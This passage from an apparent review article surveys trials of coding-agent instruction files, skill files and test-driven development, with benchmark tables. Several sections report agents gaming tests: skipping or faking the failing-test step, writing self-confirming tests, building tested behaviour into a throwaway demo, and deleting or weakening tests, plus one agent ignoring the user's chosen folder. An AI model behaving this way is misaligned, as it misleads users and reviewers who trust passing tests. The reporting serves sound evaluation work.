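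A single warning in an instruction file can save an agent time. In Khatri's trial, the AGENTS.md file for opshin warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.7 times per attempt without the file and 2.4 times with it, and its average running time fell from 45 minutes to 34. Khatri found this pattern after the main analysis, in only five tasks, and Codex was no faster with the file. But the warning could plausibly explain the time saved, because an agent can't easily learn how slow the suite is without running it.

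Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also report a large effect on correctness in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*. Rule files raised the pass rate by 13.8 points on what they call a "discriminative subset" of SWE-bench Verified, and random rules helped as much as expert-chosen ones. This suggests that the benefit came from something other than the experts' knowledge, such as the agent working more carefully when it has any rules at all. The effect size is a poor guide to ordinary work, because a subset chosen to separate good configurations from bad ones will tend to show larger differences than a full benchmark.

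Zhang and colleagues also tested rules individually. Every rule that helped was a prohibition, such as "do not refactor unrelated code", and every rule that did harm was a positive instruction, such as "follow code style". This resembles the ETH result, where instructions to do more led to extra work without a clear gain. A prohibition can prevent work that might break something.

An average over several agents can hide a larger effect on one of them. On CTXBENCH, generated files lowered Claude Code's pass rate by 8 points and changed the other three agents' rates by less than 4 points in either direction. Some of that drop may be chance, but a team should still test its file with the agent it uses, and again when it changes agents.

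### Conventions that hidden tests ignore

All of the ETH and Khatri tasks were in Python, which is common in training data. The models may already know the usual Python tools and project layouts, in which case a file explaining them adds little. Gloaguen and colleagues expect that files could matter more for less common languages and toolchains, but they did not test this. They used models from 2025. Khatri used newer ones, but his trial is too small to show whether the effect of a file has changed since then.

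A larger problem is that both trials score only whether code passes hidden tests, which usually don't check a project's conventions. According to Lulla and colleagues, such conventions are among the most common contents of instruction files. A team might require a particular library for dates, a standard format for error messages, or an audit log entry for every change to a user's account. CTXBENCH is especially unlikely to test such rules, because the researchers removed checks that the task description did not justify.

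A file that does exactly what its writers wanted could still lower the pass rate, if following the convention takes effort or leads to an occasional mistake. Zhang and colleagues found that the rule "follow code style" made agents less likely to pass the tests, but several developers sharing a codebase might accept that loss in exchange for code that everyone can read.

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a file can change what agents produce. In the study, a house rule required a particular comment at the start of every function, and agents without the file never wrote it in 1,669 functions. Better coding ability would not lead a model to guess such a rule.

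A useful test of this kind of instruction would compare the number of violations, and the time reviewers spend correcting them, with and without the file. Neither Gloaguen and colleagues nor Khatri measured this. Their results are a good reason to delete a generated overview of a well-documented repository, which costs money and doesn't help the agent navigate the code, but not to delete the rule about audit logs. If that rule is important, the team may also want an automated check for it, since the test suite can pass even when the agent doesn't follow the rule.

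## Trials of skill files

Because skills load only when needed, they can hold more detail than an instruction file. Researchers disagree on whether that detail helps. In 2026 trials, skills raised one set of pass rates by 16.6 percentage points, left another almost unchanged and slightly lowered a third.

### Large gains on specialist tasks

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 87 tasks in eight fields, from estimating flood risk to repairing a software build. Most of the tasks would take a human specialist one to four hours. Each task came with a few skills that people had selected for it, and each agent made three attempts with the skills available and three without. The instructions never named a skill, so the agent had to decide from the skills' descriptions whether to open one.

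Across 18 combinations of model and harness, skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination gained between 4.1 points (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) and 25.7 points (GLM 5.1). On the flood task, agents without the skill improvised their statistics and passed 1.9% of the time. With the skill, which specified the distribution that US government hydrologists use and the functions to compute it, they passed 68.5% of the time.

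Pass rates rose less in software engineering, from 37.6% to 49.2% on 16 tasks. About half of that gain comes from one task on caching for language models, where the pass rate rose from 1.9% to 94.4%. The average gain on the other 15 tasks is about 6 points. Li and colleagues suggest that skills add less in fields that a model's training already covers well.

The five tasks with the longest skill text gained only 0.7 points, while tasks with short or medium-length text gained about 20. This is weak evidence that shorter skills work better, because the tasks differed and nobody tested a shortened version of the same skill. Skills lowered the pass rate on 13 tasks, in some cases because they led the agent to use a more elaborate method than the task needed.

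### Gains and model strength

The gains in *SkillsBench* did not shrink steadily as models improved. This table gives some of the combinations, with gains calculated from unrounded pass rates:

| Harness and model | Without skills | With skills | Gain in points | Gain as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Opus 4.7 | 42.1% | 53.1% | 11.1 | 19% |
| OpenHands, Opus 4.8 | 45.7% | 54.1% | 8.4 | 16% |
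| OpenHands, MiniMax M2.7 | 18.1% | 34.9% | 16.8 | 21% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax M3 | 29.7% | 53.0% | 23.3 | 33% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 61.2% | 18.2 | 32% |

The newer Opus model gained less from skills than its predecessor, while the newer MiniMax model gained more. The difference between the two Opus models could easily be chance, since each pass rate has a margin of error of about 6 points. Across all 18 combinations, the correlation between the pass rate without skills and the gain is close to zero. Without Flash Lite, which may have been too weak to use the skills, the correlation is about −0.3, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

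The harness seems to matter at least as much. Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Claude Code and 11.1 in OpenHands, although it opened the skills slightly less often in Claude Code (68% of runs, against 74%). The larger gain in Claude Code must come from what happened after the agent opened a skill.

These results also give some support to the prediction about cost. GPT-5.4 Mini with skills passed 41.4% of tasks at about $0.30 per attempt. Opus 4.7 without skills, in Claude Code, passed 43.0% at about $5.21. The comparison omits the cost of writing the skills, and the researchers chose tasks on which skills help.

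### Skills that models wrote for themselves

Li and colleagues also had agents write their own skills, using three combinations of model and coding tool. One session read the task and wrote a skill without solving it, and a fresh session then attempted the task with only that skill. Pass rates were lower than with no skill, by 8.1 points for Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 in Codex and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI. The human-selected skills had raised pass rates for the same three combinations by 18 to 25 points.

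The cause of the loss is unclear. In one Claude Code run, the agent used up its attempt writing the skill and never produced a solution. In another task, the skill labelled the measurements as millimetres, and the agent's answer was wrong by a factor of 1,000, though the researchers later changed the test to accept that reading as well. In Codex and Gemini CLI, the agents never mentioned the new skill in ten of the twelve runs that the researchers read. An unopened skill can't lower the score by 11 points, so either those runs were unusual or something else in the set-up caused the loss.

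The experiment is therefore weak evidence that models can't write useful skills. An agent that writes a skill before doing the work has little new information to record. Lin and colleagues' system had information about which attempts had failed when it wrote the lessons in its evolved harness, and those lessons helped.

### Public skills on ordinary software work

*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started from skills instead of tasks, pairing each of 98 public skills for software work with a real GitHub repository. For each skill, a model wrote ten requirements that covered the skill's subject but not its methods, and tests to check them. The agents were Codex with GPT-5.4-mini or Kimi-K2.6, and Claude Code with Kimi-K2.6 or Haiku 4.5. Each of these four combinations attempted every requirement once with the skill and once without, which gave 3,920 pairs of runs. The prompt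 named the skill, so the agent could not overlook it.

The average share of tests passed rose from 76.6% to 76.9%. Of the 98 skills, four had a statistically significant benefit, two did statistically significant harm, and 92 had no detectable effect. Some of the six significant results may be due to chance, since at a 5% threshold about five of 98 useless skills would appear significant. But ten requirements are too few to detect a small effect, so some of the 92 may be slightly useful.

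The largest effects are more convincing, because they went in the same direction with all four agents. One skill explained how to use Viper, a library that reads a program's settings from files and environment variables. Agents used Viper in all 40 runs with the skill, but in only 20 of 40 without it. In many of the other 20, they wrote their own settings code, which passed their own tests but failed the hidden ones. The skill raised the average share of tests passed from 59.6% to 77.3%. The models evidently knew about Viper, since agents often used it without help, so the skill mostly led them to choose it and follow a procedure they might otherwise have skipped. At the other extreme, a skill on concurrent Python code lowered the share by 17 percentage points.

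A skill can also lead an agent to go against the user's instructions. One task asked for four workflow files in a folder called ci/. The skill contained a template for almost the same kind of file, whose first line placed it in .github/workflows/. Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 copied the template, including that location. It passed all 16 checks without the skill and two with it. The skill therefore reduced the user's control as well as the score. The other three agents scored about the same on this skill's ten requirements with or without it.

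Trials of a skill for Vitest, a tool that runs JavaScript tests, fit the prediction that a layer stops helping once the agent does the same thing unprompted. Without the skill, Codex with GPT-5.4-mini installed the missing test software in four of ten runs. With it, Codex did so in all ten, and its score rose by 41 points. The other three agents installed the software in nine or ten runs without the skill, and it did not reliably help them.

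Han and colleagues conclude more generally that a skill's value depends on the agent and model. They note that 40 of the 98 skills helped Kimi-K2.6 in one harness and harmed it in the other. But skills with no effect at all would produce much the same pattern, because chance would decide whether each one appeared to help or harm. The Vitest logs are better evidence because they show what the skill changed in one agent and why it had nothing to change in the others.

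### A control for the length of the text

*Signal or Noise?* (Yang and Fan, August 2026) found that skills slightly lowered agents' performance on web development tasks, on average. The study used 31 public skills and 50 projects, each a chain of 20 tasks in which later tasks build on earlier ones. Yang and Fan read through all 1,550 pairs of skill and project and kept the 117 in which the skill matched the project's main technology. The main measure was Pass@2, the share of tasks the agent passes when allowed two attempts at each.

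Skills lowered average Pass@2 by 1.3 to 4.2 points, depending on the model. They increased token use by 72% to 91% for three models and by 394% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose runs without a skill often failed early and so used few tokens. Between 17% and 36% of the skill-project pairs improved. The losses are small compared with the variation between repeats, as Sonnet 4's average moved by about 4 points between runs of the same experiment. For GPT-5.1, the margin of error includes zero effect.

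Yang and Fan also tried to find out why scores fell. A skill might contain bad advice for the task, or any text of that length might distract the model. Comparing runs with and without the skill can't separate these explanations, because adding a skill also lengthens the prompt. So they added a third condition, which gave the agent an irrelevant skill within 5% of the matching skill's length. They estimated the effect of length by comparing the irrelevant skill with no skill, and the effect of content by comparing the matching skill with the irrelevant one.

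| Model | Total change in Pass@2 | Due to length | Due to content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.2 | −3.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | −2.3 | −3.5 | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2.0 | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | −1.3 | −0.2 | −1.1 |

For Sonnet 4 and Qwen, most of the loss came from the added length, so a shorter skill might have done no harm. For the other two models, length alone made little difference and the advice seems to have caused the loss, though these effects are only about one point. A model may try to follow an irrelevant skill, which would make the estimated effect of length too large.

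Neither of the earlier benchmarks had such a control. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of their gain could come from the extra text rather than the procedures in it. This is plausible, since Zhang and colleagues found that random rules helped coding agents as much as expert ones. The near-zero average in *SWE-Skills-Bench* could also be the result of useful advice offset by harm from the added length.

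The most reliable losses in the web study were on easy tasks, where Pass@2 fell by 4 to 11 points. This fits the break-even model, since easy tasks have more passes that a skill can turn into failures. In one example, a test searched a page for the text "Create Blog" and failed because both a heading and a button had that label. Without a skill, Sonnet 4 renamed the button "Submit" on its second attempt and passed. With the skill's instruction to restate the action in button labels, it chose "Create Blog Post" and failed again. A team might well prefer "Create Blog Post", but the benchmark counted it as an error because of how the test searched for text.

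Yang and Fan then removed one kind of content at a time from skills in five pairs where the skill had helped. Rules about what to avoid gave the most reliable benefit, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding on prohibitions. Code examples used almost a quarter of the input tokens and had no effect on average. They raised DeepSeek's score by 8 points and lowered the score of Sonnet 4, the strongest of the models, by 15. Five hand-selected pairs can't establish a general rule, but the results are a reason to check whether old examples now make a better model perform worse.

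### Following the skill and finishing the task

Tessl, which sells tools for managing skills, reports gains close to those in *SkillsBench*. In *Claude Fable 5 vs Opus 4.8*, Fortuin and Fernandez (2026) ran both models on 917 scenarios Tessl built from published skills. With the relevant skill in context, Fable 5's overall score rose from 75.7 to 92.9 and Opus 4.8's from 74.5 to 92.0. Fortuin and Fernandez conclude that the skill matters far more than the choice between the two models.

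The overall score is a weighted average of two others. One measures whether the agent worked the way the skill prescribes, and it rose by more than 27 points for both models. The other measures whether the agent reached the goal, and it rose by less than 5. An agent that has never seen a skill can follow its conventions only by luck, so much of the overall gain comes from how Tessl designed the test. The gain in task completion is the better figure to compare with a pass rate.

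The larger number is still useful to a team that wants control over how the agent works, because it suggests that both models usually follow a skill's conventions when they have the skill. It also fits the prediction that information a model can't guess stays valuable as models get stronger, but this is a weak test because the two models scored less than 1.5 points apart without skills. Fortuin and Fernandez have a commercial interest in the result, and they left out 26 tasks that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 completed.

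### Why the trials disagree

The kind of work probably explains much of the difference between the trials' results. Li and colleagues found their largest average gain in natural science, where the right procedure may be standard in a laboratory but rare in a model's training data. The other two trials covered familiar libraries and web frameworks. Model strength is a less likely explanation. If skills mainly helped weak models, the small, cheap models in *SWE-Skills-Bench* should have gained a lot, but they did not.

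The researchers also chose tasks differently. Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Suppose a skill adds 20 points on a quarter of the tasks in its field and nothing on the rest. The average gain is 5 points, but a benchmark that keeps only the tasks with a measurable difference will show a gain of 20. Like Tessl, Han and colleagues also built tasks around skills, but they didn't drop tasks just because the skill failed to help. All three sets of tasks contain more work suited to a skill than an ordinary week's work would.

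The quality of the skills differed too. Li and colleagues used skills from the top quarter by their own quality score, which averaged 10.1 out of 12, compared with 6.2 for all public skills. Hong, Imani and Ahmed (2026), in *From Anatomy to Smells*, checked 238 widely used skill files against 26 authoring guidelines and found that over 99% broke at least one. This suggests that few public skills have been carefully edited, though breaking a single guideline may be harmless.

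Finally, agents in *SkillsBench* could choose not to open a skill, while Yang and Fan put the main file into every prompt. Their method is closer to how an instruction file works, and it probably made the added length more harmful. In all of these trials, people had already matched the skill to the task. A developer's agent may have to find the right skill among dozens, and can miss it or open the wrong one.

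*SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned experiment to measure this problem. Each agent will work with no skill, with a skill that a person picked, and with an installed library it has to choose from. The gap between the last two conditions will measure how much performance is lost when the agent has to find the skill itself. The experiment will also test every model in every harness, with and without memory of earlier work. There are no results yet, and the first four tasks are in materials science and biology, so results for software may differ.

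### Testing one skill

A team can get a more relevant answer from its own work. Suppose it wants to know whether to keep its skill for database migrations, the scripts that change a database's structure. The skill explains how to write a migration in the team's framework and requires a rollback script that reverses the change. The numbers in this example are invented unless a source is named.

The team first writes down what the skill is for, which here is to help the agent write migrations that work and to make sure each one can be reversed. The hidden tests measure whether the migrations work. Reversibility needs its own check, because a migration can pass every test without a rollback script.

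Next, the team takes 30 migrations from its own history and restores the repository to its state before each one. The tasks should come from past requests rather than from the skill's text, or they will favour the skill. The team also adds a few requests unrelated to databases, to see whether the agent opens the skill needlessly. Two more requests should contradict the skill, such as by asking for a file in an unusual folder, to see whether the agent still obeys the user. The team scores these extra requests separately.

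The agent attempts each of the 30 migrations three times with the skill and three times without it, which makes 180 runs. All the team's other skills stay installed, so the agent has to find this one as it would in normal use. The rest of the setup can follow the protocol in *SkillBuffBench*. Every run starts in a new session and a clean workspace with no memory of earlier runs, both conditions have the same limits on time and tokens, and the team repeats any run that a network fault interrupts. At the $0.74 per task that Fortuin and Fernandez report for Opus 4.8, the 180 runs would cost about $130. The staff time needed to prepare the tasks and tests would probably cost more.

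| Successful runs out of 90 | Current model, no skill | Current model, skill | New model, no skill | New model, skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the hidden tests | 63 | 69 | 80 | 79 |
| Included a rollback script | 31 | 84 | 35 | 88 |

With the current model, the skill added six passes. By task, the agent did better on six migrations, worse on three and the same on 21. A split at least that uneven would happen about half the time even if the skill did nothing. Like Khatri's trial, this one is too small to detect anything but a large effect on the pass rate. But the effect on rollback scripts is far too large to be chance, and the team should keep the skill for that reason. It should also add an automated check that rejects a migration without a rollback script, because the agent still left it out in six runs.

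The logs help explain a disappointing result by showing whether the agent opened the skill. If it rarely did, the team should rewrite the description before changing the instructions. If the agent opened the skill and did worse, a control run with an irrelevant skill of the same length can show whether to shorten the text or correct it. The team needs this control only to work out how to repair the skill, not to decide whether to keep it.

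When a new model arrives, the team runs the same tasks again with and without the skill. The new model passes just as often without it. Testing only with the skill would have shown passes rising from 69 to 79, which might have made the skill look more useful than before. The team can now try deleting the explanation of how to write a migration, but it should keep the rollback requirement, because without the skill the new model includes the rollback script in only 35 of 90 runs.

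The team should test the shortened skill once more before replacing the old one, because the removed explanation may have helped the agent follow the requirement, as the arguments for the test-first rule seem to have done in Superpowers. The team should also retest the skill after changing the harness, which determines how the agent finds and loads skills. If the new model passes nearly every old task, the team should add harder ones to find out whether the skill helps with the work it plans to give that model next.

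## Test-driven development inside the agent's loop

Superpowers and several other skill collections include instructions for agents to practise test-driven development (TDD), writing each failing test before the code that passes it. TDD was designed for human programmers. It makes them decide what the code should do before they write it, and it limits how much can go wrong between test runs. An agent can follow the same steps without anyone deciding what the code should do, so TDD's value may depend on which steps a person still does.

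Birgitta Böckeler of the software consultancy Thoughtworks describes three ways to do test-driven development with a coding agent in *TDD inside the agent loop* (2026), an article on Martin Fowler's website. A person can write the tests, in plain language or in code, and leave the implementation to the agent. The agent can write each failing test and wait for a person to confirm that it checks the right behaviour. Or the agent can do every step itself, writing the test, checking that it fails, writing the code and checking that the test passes. Böckeler says this last arrangement is now by far the most common.

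### What a failing test proves

Suppose a login should expire after thirty minutes. A programmer writes a test that logs in, moves the clock forward thirty-one minutes and checks that the login page appears. The test fails because nobody has written the expiry code yet. A person who reads the test and the failure learns what behaviour the team wants and that the test can detect when it is missing.

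Unless someone checks why a test failed, the failure shows only that the agent ran a command that reported an error. The cause could be a misspelt name or a missing package. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, a survey by Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), treats a test that doesn't compile, a fault in the environment and a failure that exposes the reported bug as three different outcomes. Software can separate some of these, for example by accepting a failure only if the program ran and returned the wrong answer.

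Software can't determine whether a test's expected answer is right. An agent that assumes logins should last a day can write a test for that, watch it fail, write the code and watch the test pass. The agent has then followed every step of TDD without checking whether a day is the right length.

Agents working alone don't always follow the routine either. In Böckeler's sessions, they sometimes skipped or faked the step where the new test should fail, or wrote so much code at once that the next test passed immediately. Some tests ran the program a second time to produce the "expected" answer, so they would have passed almost regardless of what the program did. Writing the test first is supposed to prevent this, because the program doesn't yet exist to supply the answer.

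Human-written tests can also fail to convey what their writer intended. Liang, Gan and colleagues describe an experiment in which the model Qwen3.6-27B had to implement one of two rules. When the prompt stated the rule in words, the model always followed it. When only the tests showed which rule applied, it switched correctly between the two in 61% of cases, with an uncertainty range of 43% to 77%. Anyone writing tests for an agent should therefore also state the rule in words.

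### An experiment on the order of work

Böckeler tested whether TDD improves the code when an agent works alone. Sonnet 4.6 wrote business logic from scratch for a small, a medium and a larger Python task. Only some runs received TDD instructions, but all had to reach at least 80% test coverage. Opus 4.8 then ranked the solutions in each batch without knowing how Sonnet had produced them.

Böckeler also reported mutation scores for most batches. A mutation score is the share of deliberately planted bugs that the tests catch. In this table, each pair of scores follows the same order as the ranks:

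| Batch | Ranks without TDD | Ranks with TDD | Mutation scores without TDD | Mutation scores with TDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small task | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 89.6%, 92.3% | 93.6%, 93.2% |
| Medium task, round 1 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 84.2%, 89.6% | 81.0%, 77.3% |
| Medium task, round 2 | 1, 3 | 4, 6 | – | – |
| Medium task, round 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 4 | 89.6%, 84.2% | 90.2%, 81.1% |
| Larger task | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 86.9%, 89.4% | 85.6%, 85.2% |

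The TDD solutions ranked slightly lower overall, and their mutation scores were no better. Böckeler calls the sample very small, and it is smaller than it looks in the table. The five batches contain only six different solutions without TDD, because all three rounds of the medium task reused the same two.

The judge, Opus, was also inconsistent about those two solutions. In round 1, it ranked the solution with 75 tests above the one with 107 and reported no correctness bugs in the higher-ranked one. In round 2, it reversed their order. In round 3, it found that the solution with 75 tests crashed on certain invalid numbers, although the code had not changed. Differences of one or two places in the ranking between workflows therefore mean little.

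The token counts differ more clearly. TDD runs used 8.5 times as many tokens as the other runs on the small task, 3 times as many on the medium one and 4.9 times as many on the larger one. These totals count cached text every time the agent reread it, so the difference in price would be smaller.

TDD probably used more tokens because of its many small steps, each of which makes the agent reread the conversation. Writing tests first doesn't seem to be the cause. In round 2, Böckeler added two runs that wrote all their tests before the code instead of working through them one at a time. These runs used about 270,000 and 620,000 tokens, fewer than either solution without TDD, and ranked fifth and second of six.

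Small steps may also have made the designs worse. Opus examined the session logs, this time knowing which workflow each run had used. It found that the runs without TDD and the two test-first runs had worked out a full design before writing anything. The TDD runs built the design test by test and often kept the structure the first test had suggested. For round 3, Böckeler put more emphasis on design and tidying in the TDD prompt. The two resulting solutions ranked first and last.

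TDD produced shorter test suites, which the ranking doesn't reward but a person who has to read them might prefer. These suites had 20 to 51 tests, compared with 58 to 107 for the other solutions, and caught a similar share of planted bugs. But the longer suites may cover unusual inputs that the planted bugs didn't involve, and in round 2 both TDD solutions crashed on malformed input.

Frisinger (2026) argues in *Agents Should Do TDD* that TDD never depended on having a human in the loop. In Frisinger's view, TDD is a constrained search for code that is correct and easy to change, and it should work for the same reasons when an agent does it. Böckeler's experiment can't settle this because no run followed TDD perfectly and nobody had to change the code afterwards. A better test would have agents add features to each solution and count what breaks. Until someone runs that test, Böckeler's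 response seems reasonable. She does not ask agents to write tests first, and she uses mutation testing to check whether the tests are any good.

### Bug fixes and broken tests

Every run in Böckeler's experiment produced tests, so it can't show whether an agent needs to write them. Chen, Peng and colleagues studied this in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026), using mini-SWE-agent on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of the tasks and wrote new test files on 2.4% of them, while Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and wrote new test files on 97.6%.

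Those two models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also changed the prompts of four models to encourage or discourage writing new test files. Depending on the model, the agent changed its behaviour as requested on 37% to 93% of tasks. The number of tasks solved changed by at most 13 out of 500, and no change was statistically significant. For three of the models, the number of calls or tokens changed substantially.

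The test files mattered so little partly because they had more statements that print a value than statements that check one, so the agents were largely using them to see what the program did. Their small effect is a good reason not to require new tests just to improve a bug fix, but a weaker reason to stop keeping tests. These repositories already had extensive tests that the agents could run, and the benchmark doesn't measure whether a new test would catch a later bug.

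Existing tests also show whether a fix causes a regression, which means breaking something that used to work. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) tried to reduce regressions on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small model running on consumer hardware. It compared three set-ups. The first used the default prompt, the second added TDD instructions, and the third added those instructions and a map showing which tests cover each source file. A short skill told the agent to look up the relevant tests in the map and run them.

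| | Default prompt | TDD instructions | TDD instructions and test map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Tasks with a patch | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Working tests that the patches broke | 562 of 9,245 (6.08%) | 799 of 8,040 (9.94%) | 155 of 8,536 (1.82%) |
| Patches that broke at least one test | 30.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Alonso and colleagues conclude that knowing which tests to check matters more to an agent than having a procedure. They suggest that the long TDD instructions crowded useful code out of the model's small context window and encouraged more ambitious changes. The number of broken tests fits this explanation, but that number depends heavily on a few tasks.

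Four patches account for 683 of the 799 tests that broke under the TDD instructions. On two of those four tasks, the agent with the default prompt produced no patch, so it could not break any tests. The agent with the test map produced no patch on any of the four. On the other tasks, the agent with the test map broke 155 tests, while the agent with TDD instructions alone broke 116.

As Alonso and colleagues believe, the map may still have helped by leading the agent to give up on dangerous changes. Submitting nothing is better than breaking 352 tests. But the agent with only TDD instructions also gave up on about a quarter of the tasks, and the researchers report no significance tests. They also didn't test the map without the TDD instructions in this part of the study, so the results can't show that a team should replace one with the other.

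In a second trial, on 25 tasks with a different small model, adding the map as a skill raised the number solved from six to eight, a gain that could easily be chance. Neither version caused regressions. Alonso and colleagues caution that TDD instructions may not harm the most capable models, since the same text would take up a smaller share of a larger context window.

Results for two TDD skills in *SWE-Skills-Bench* are no clearer. Liang, Gan and colleagues report that, with Claude Code and Haiku 4.5, one skill raised the pass rate from 21.4% to 28.6% on 14 tasks and the other lowered it from 80% to 70% on ten, a difference of one task in each case.

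### Test feedback for web applications

The strongest results for TDD come from web applications, where an agent may not be able to tell from a terminal whether a button works. *From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications* (Liang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents TDDev, in which one agent writes the application and another tests it in a browser, much like the separate evaluator in Anthropic's harness. Each test lists steps and an expected result, such as posting a product and then seeing it on the homepage. When a test fails, the coding agent receives a report of what the tester tried and where it got stuck.

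The researchers compared three versions of this loop on 20 applications. One builds a single feature at a time and reruns the earlier tests after each attempt. Another builds the whole application and then repairs it in up to five rounds. The third gives the agent the testing tools and TDD instructions and lets it decide when to use them. A baseline agent saw the same tests but got no testing tools or feedback.

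A partly passed test counts as half a pass in the scores below. "Minimal" is an agent that can only read files, write files and run commands.

| Coding agent and model | Baseline | One feature at a time | Whole application first | Agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal, Sonnet 4.6 | 67.8% | 84.6% | 83.2% | 91.5% |
| Minimal, MiniMax M3 | 65.1% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 87.3% |
| OpenCode, MiniMax M3 | 72.0% | 89.2% | 88.8% | 88.9% |
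| Minimal, Qwen3.5 | 75.0% | 79.8% | 70.6% | 74.2% |
| Minimal, Qwen3.5 with Sonnet 4.6 as tester | 75.0% | 84.4% | 81.8% | 84.4% |

With Sonnet and MiniMax, every version gained at least 15 points over the baseline. The gain with OpenCode suggests that a full-featured harness doesn't replace this kind of feedback. The baseline agent also saw the tests, so a clearer description of the task can't alone explain the improvement.

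The order of work explains little of the improvement either. The version that builds the whole application before running any test reverses the order TDD prescribes, yet it gained 15.5 to 16.8 points with these two models. All three versions let the agent run the tests and repair what fails. They also used 1.5 to 7.5 million more tokens per application than the baseline with these models, and the study doesn't show what an agent could achieve by spending those tokens on other ways of checking its work.

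Qwen3.5 did not benefit reliably when it also acted as the tester. It often reported its own mistakes, such as trying to click an element by the wrong name, as application bugs. The coding agent then tried to repair code that already worked, so an unreliable tester can be worse than none. In the feature-by-feature version, the system gave up on almost half of the features. When Sonnet did the testing and Qwen3.5 still wrote the code, the share of abandoned features fell to 12% and the scores rose. Only the gain for the version in which the agent decides was statistically significant at the 5% level, but the logs make unreliable testing a convincing explanation.

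These gains probably overstate the benefit in ordinary work. The tests in the loop and the tests for the final score came from the same human-written set, so the agents could practise on what the researchers would measure. Sonnet 4.6 also graded the finished applications and may have favoured the runs where it had supplied the feedback. The MiniMax runs gained about as much without that advantage, so grader bias can't explain the whole effect.

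TDDev can write its own tests, but a person still needs to review them. Its proposed tests covered 89% of the human-written tests for 101 applications. Many of those it missed concerned details that the request had not mentioned, such as a confirmation message. In a trial with three developers, nobody had to intervene once TDDev had started building, whereas users of a similar tool without TDDev spent an average of 4.7 minutes testing and correcting. However, the developers had first revised TDDev's proposed tests, so part of their work had moved to the beginning.

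An agent can also pass the tests without delivering what the user wanted. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents had to write a software library. When they could run the tests, they put the behaviour those tests checked into a throwaway demonstration program and left the library unused or missing. Without access to the tests, they built too little of the library. So even when agents can run the tests, someone still needs to check that the tests exercise what the user asked for.

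### Enforcing the order in software

An instruction to write tests first is advisory, and in Böckeler's experiment the agent broke it to some extent in every TDD session. *Introducing Consort* (Hartman, 2026) describes a framework that enforces the order. A person first approves a specification and a list of tests, and Consort locks both. An ordinary program then selects each step, so the model can't skip one or lose its place in a long session.

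Consort creates a temporary copy of a real database for each piece of work. One agent handles the tests and another writes the code. Consort runs the tests itself and records a success only if they pass against the database copy, whatever the agents report. If they fail, the coding agent has a limited number of attempts to repair the code, and Consort flags any attempt to delete or weaken a test. Cases it can't resolve go to a person. Consort allows changes to an old test only when a later feature replaces the behaviour it checks.

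The real database is meant to stop agents from relying on mocks, which are stand-ins for parts of a system. A mock database might accept a record that the real one would reject. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that agents were more likely than other contributors to add mocks. This may partly reflect which projects use agents, since *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) shows that pooling data across projects can hide or reverse the difference within each project.

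Hartman compares Consort's features with those of Superpowers, GitHub's Spec Kit and two other frameworks, but he has not yet compared its results with those of an unenforced workflow. He presents it as a hypothesis that Consort produces better code. He has registered plans for an experiment in which the same agent would build the same software features under each framework. The experiment would count the defects that pass a framework's own checks but fail independent tests, and the tests that agents delete or weaken.

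That experiment could show whether Consort as a whole is better, but not whether enforcing the test-first order is the reason. Consort also has locked tests, a real database, human approvals and specialised agents, and the other frameworks lack some or all of these. Hartman would need to switch off one feature at a time to separate their effects. He also built one of the frameworks under test, which he acknowledges is a problem, and he plans to have outside parties run and score the study.

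In *TDD Governance for Multi-Agent Code Generation via Prompt Engineering*, Hasanli, Kotilainen and colleagues (2026) propose an even stricter design. Their software won't let the model generate code until a failing test exists. The model can only propose changes to the project's files. The software checks each proposal, applies it and runs the tests. The agent has at most three attempts to repair each failure. Hasanli and colleagues describe the architecture but don't measure its effect on the code.

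These designs show that software can enforce the order of work, but Böckeler's results give little reason to expect better code from the order alone. Locking the tests and running them outside the agent's control look more useful, because they prevent an agent from removing an inconvenient test or falsely claiming that the tests passed. A team could adopt both protections and still let the agent write the code first.

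### What comes from tests, order and attention

Most of the measured benefit comes from having good tests that the agent can run. The agent can use them to find what is broken, and a team that keeps them can detect when a later change undoes earlier work. This benefit depends on correct tests and a reliable tester, regardless of who wrote the tests or when.

None of these studies shows a clear benefit from having an agent write each test before the code. The evidence of harm is also weak and comes mostly from small new programs and small models. A team could reasonably delete the test-first instruction to save tokens, provided it checks that the remaining tests still catch planted bugs.

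A person still has to confirm that the expected result is the one people want, because neither tests nor their order can do so. Liang, Wan and colleagues cite TiCoder, a system that asks the user to confirm or reject proposed tests before it writes the code. Within five such questions, it raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt by 46 percentage points. Liang, Gan and colleagues note that the larger evaluations of this method used a correct program instead of a person to answer the questions. A real user would sometimes be unsure or wrong, so the gain in practice is probably smaller.

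Developers' own accounts also attribute the benefit of TDD to the person's involvement. *Where TDD helps me in the agent loop*, a reply to Böckeler, finds TDD most useful when the problem is hard to define in advance. Working closely with the agent on the first few tests exposes assumptions hidden in the original request. *Turns out I was wrong about TDD* describes a developer who now reviews an agent's tests before its code. These are only anecdotes, but they describe a use of TDD that Böckeler's experiment deliberately left out.

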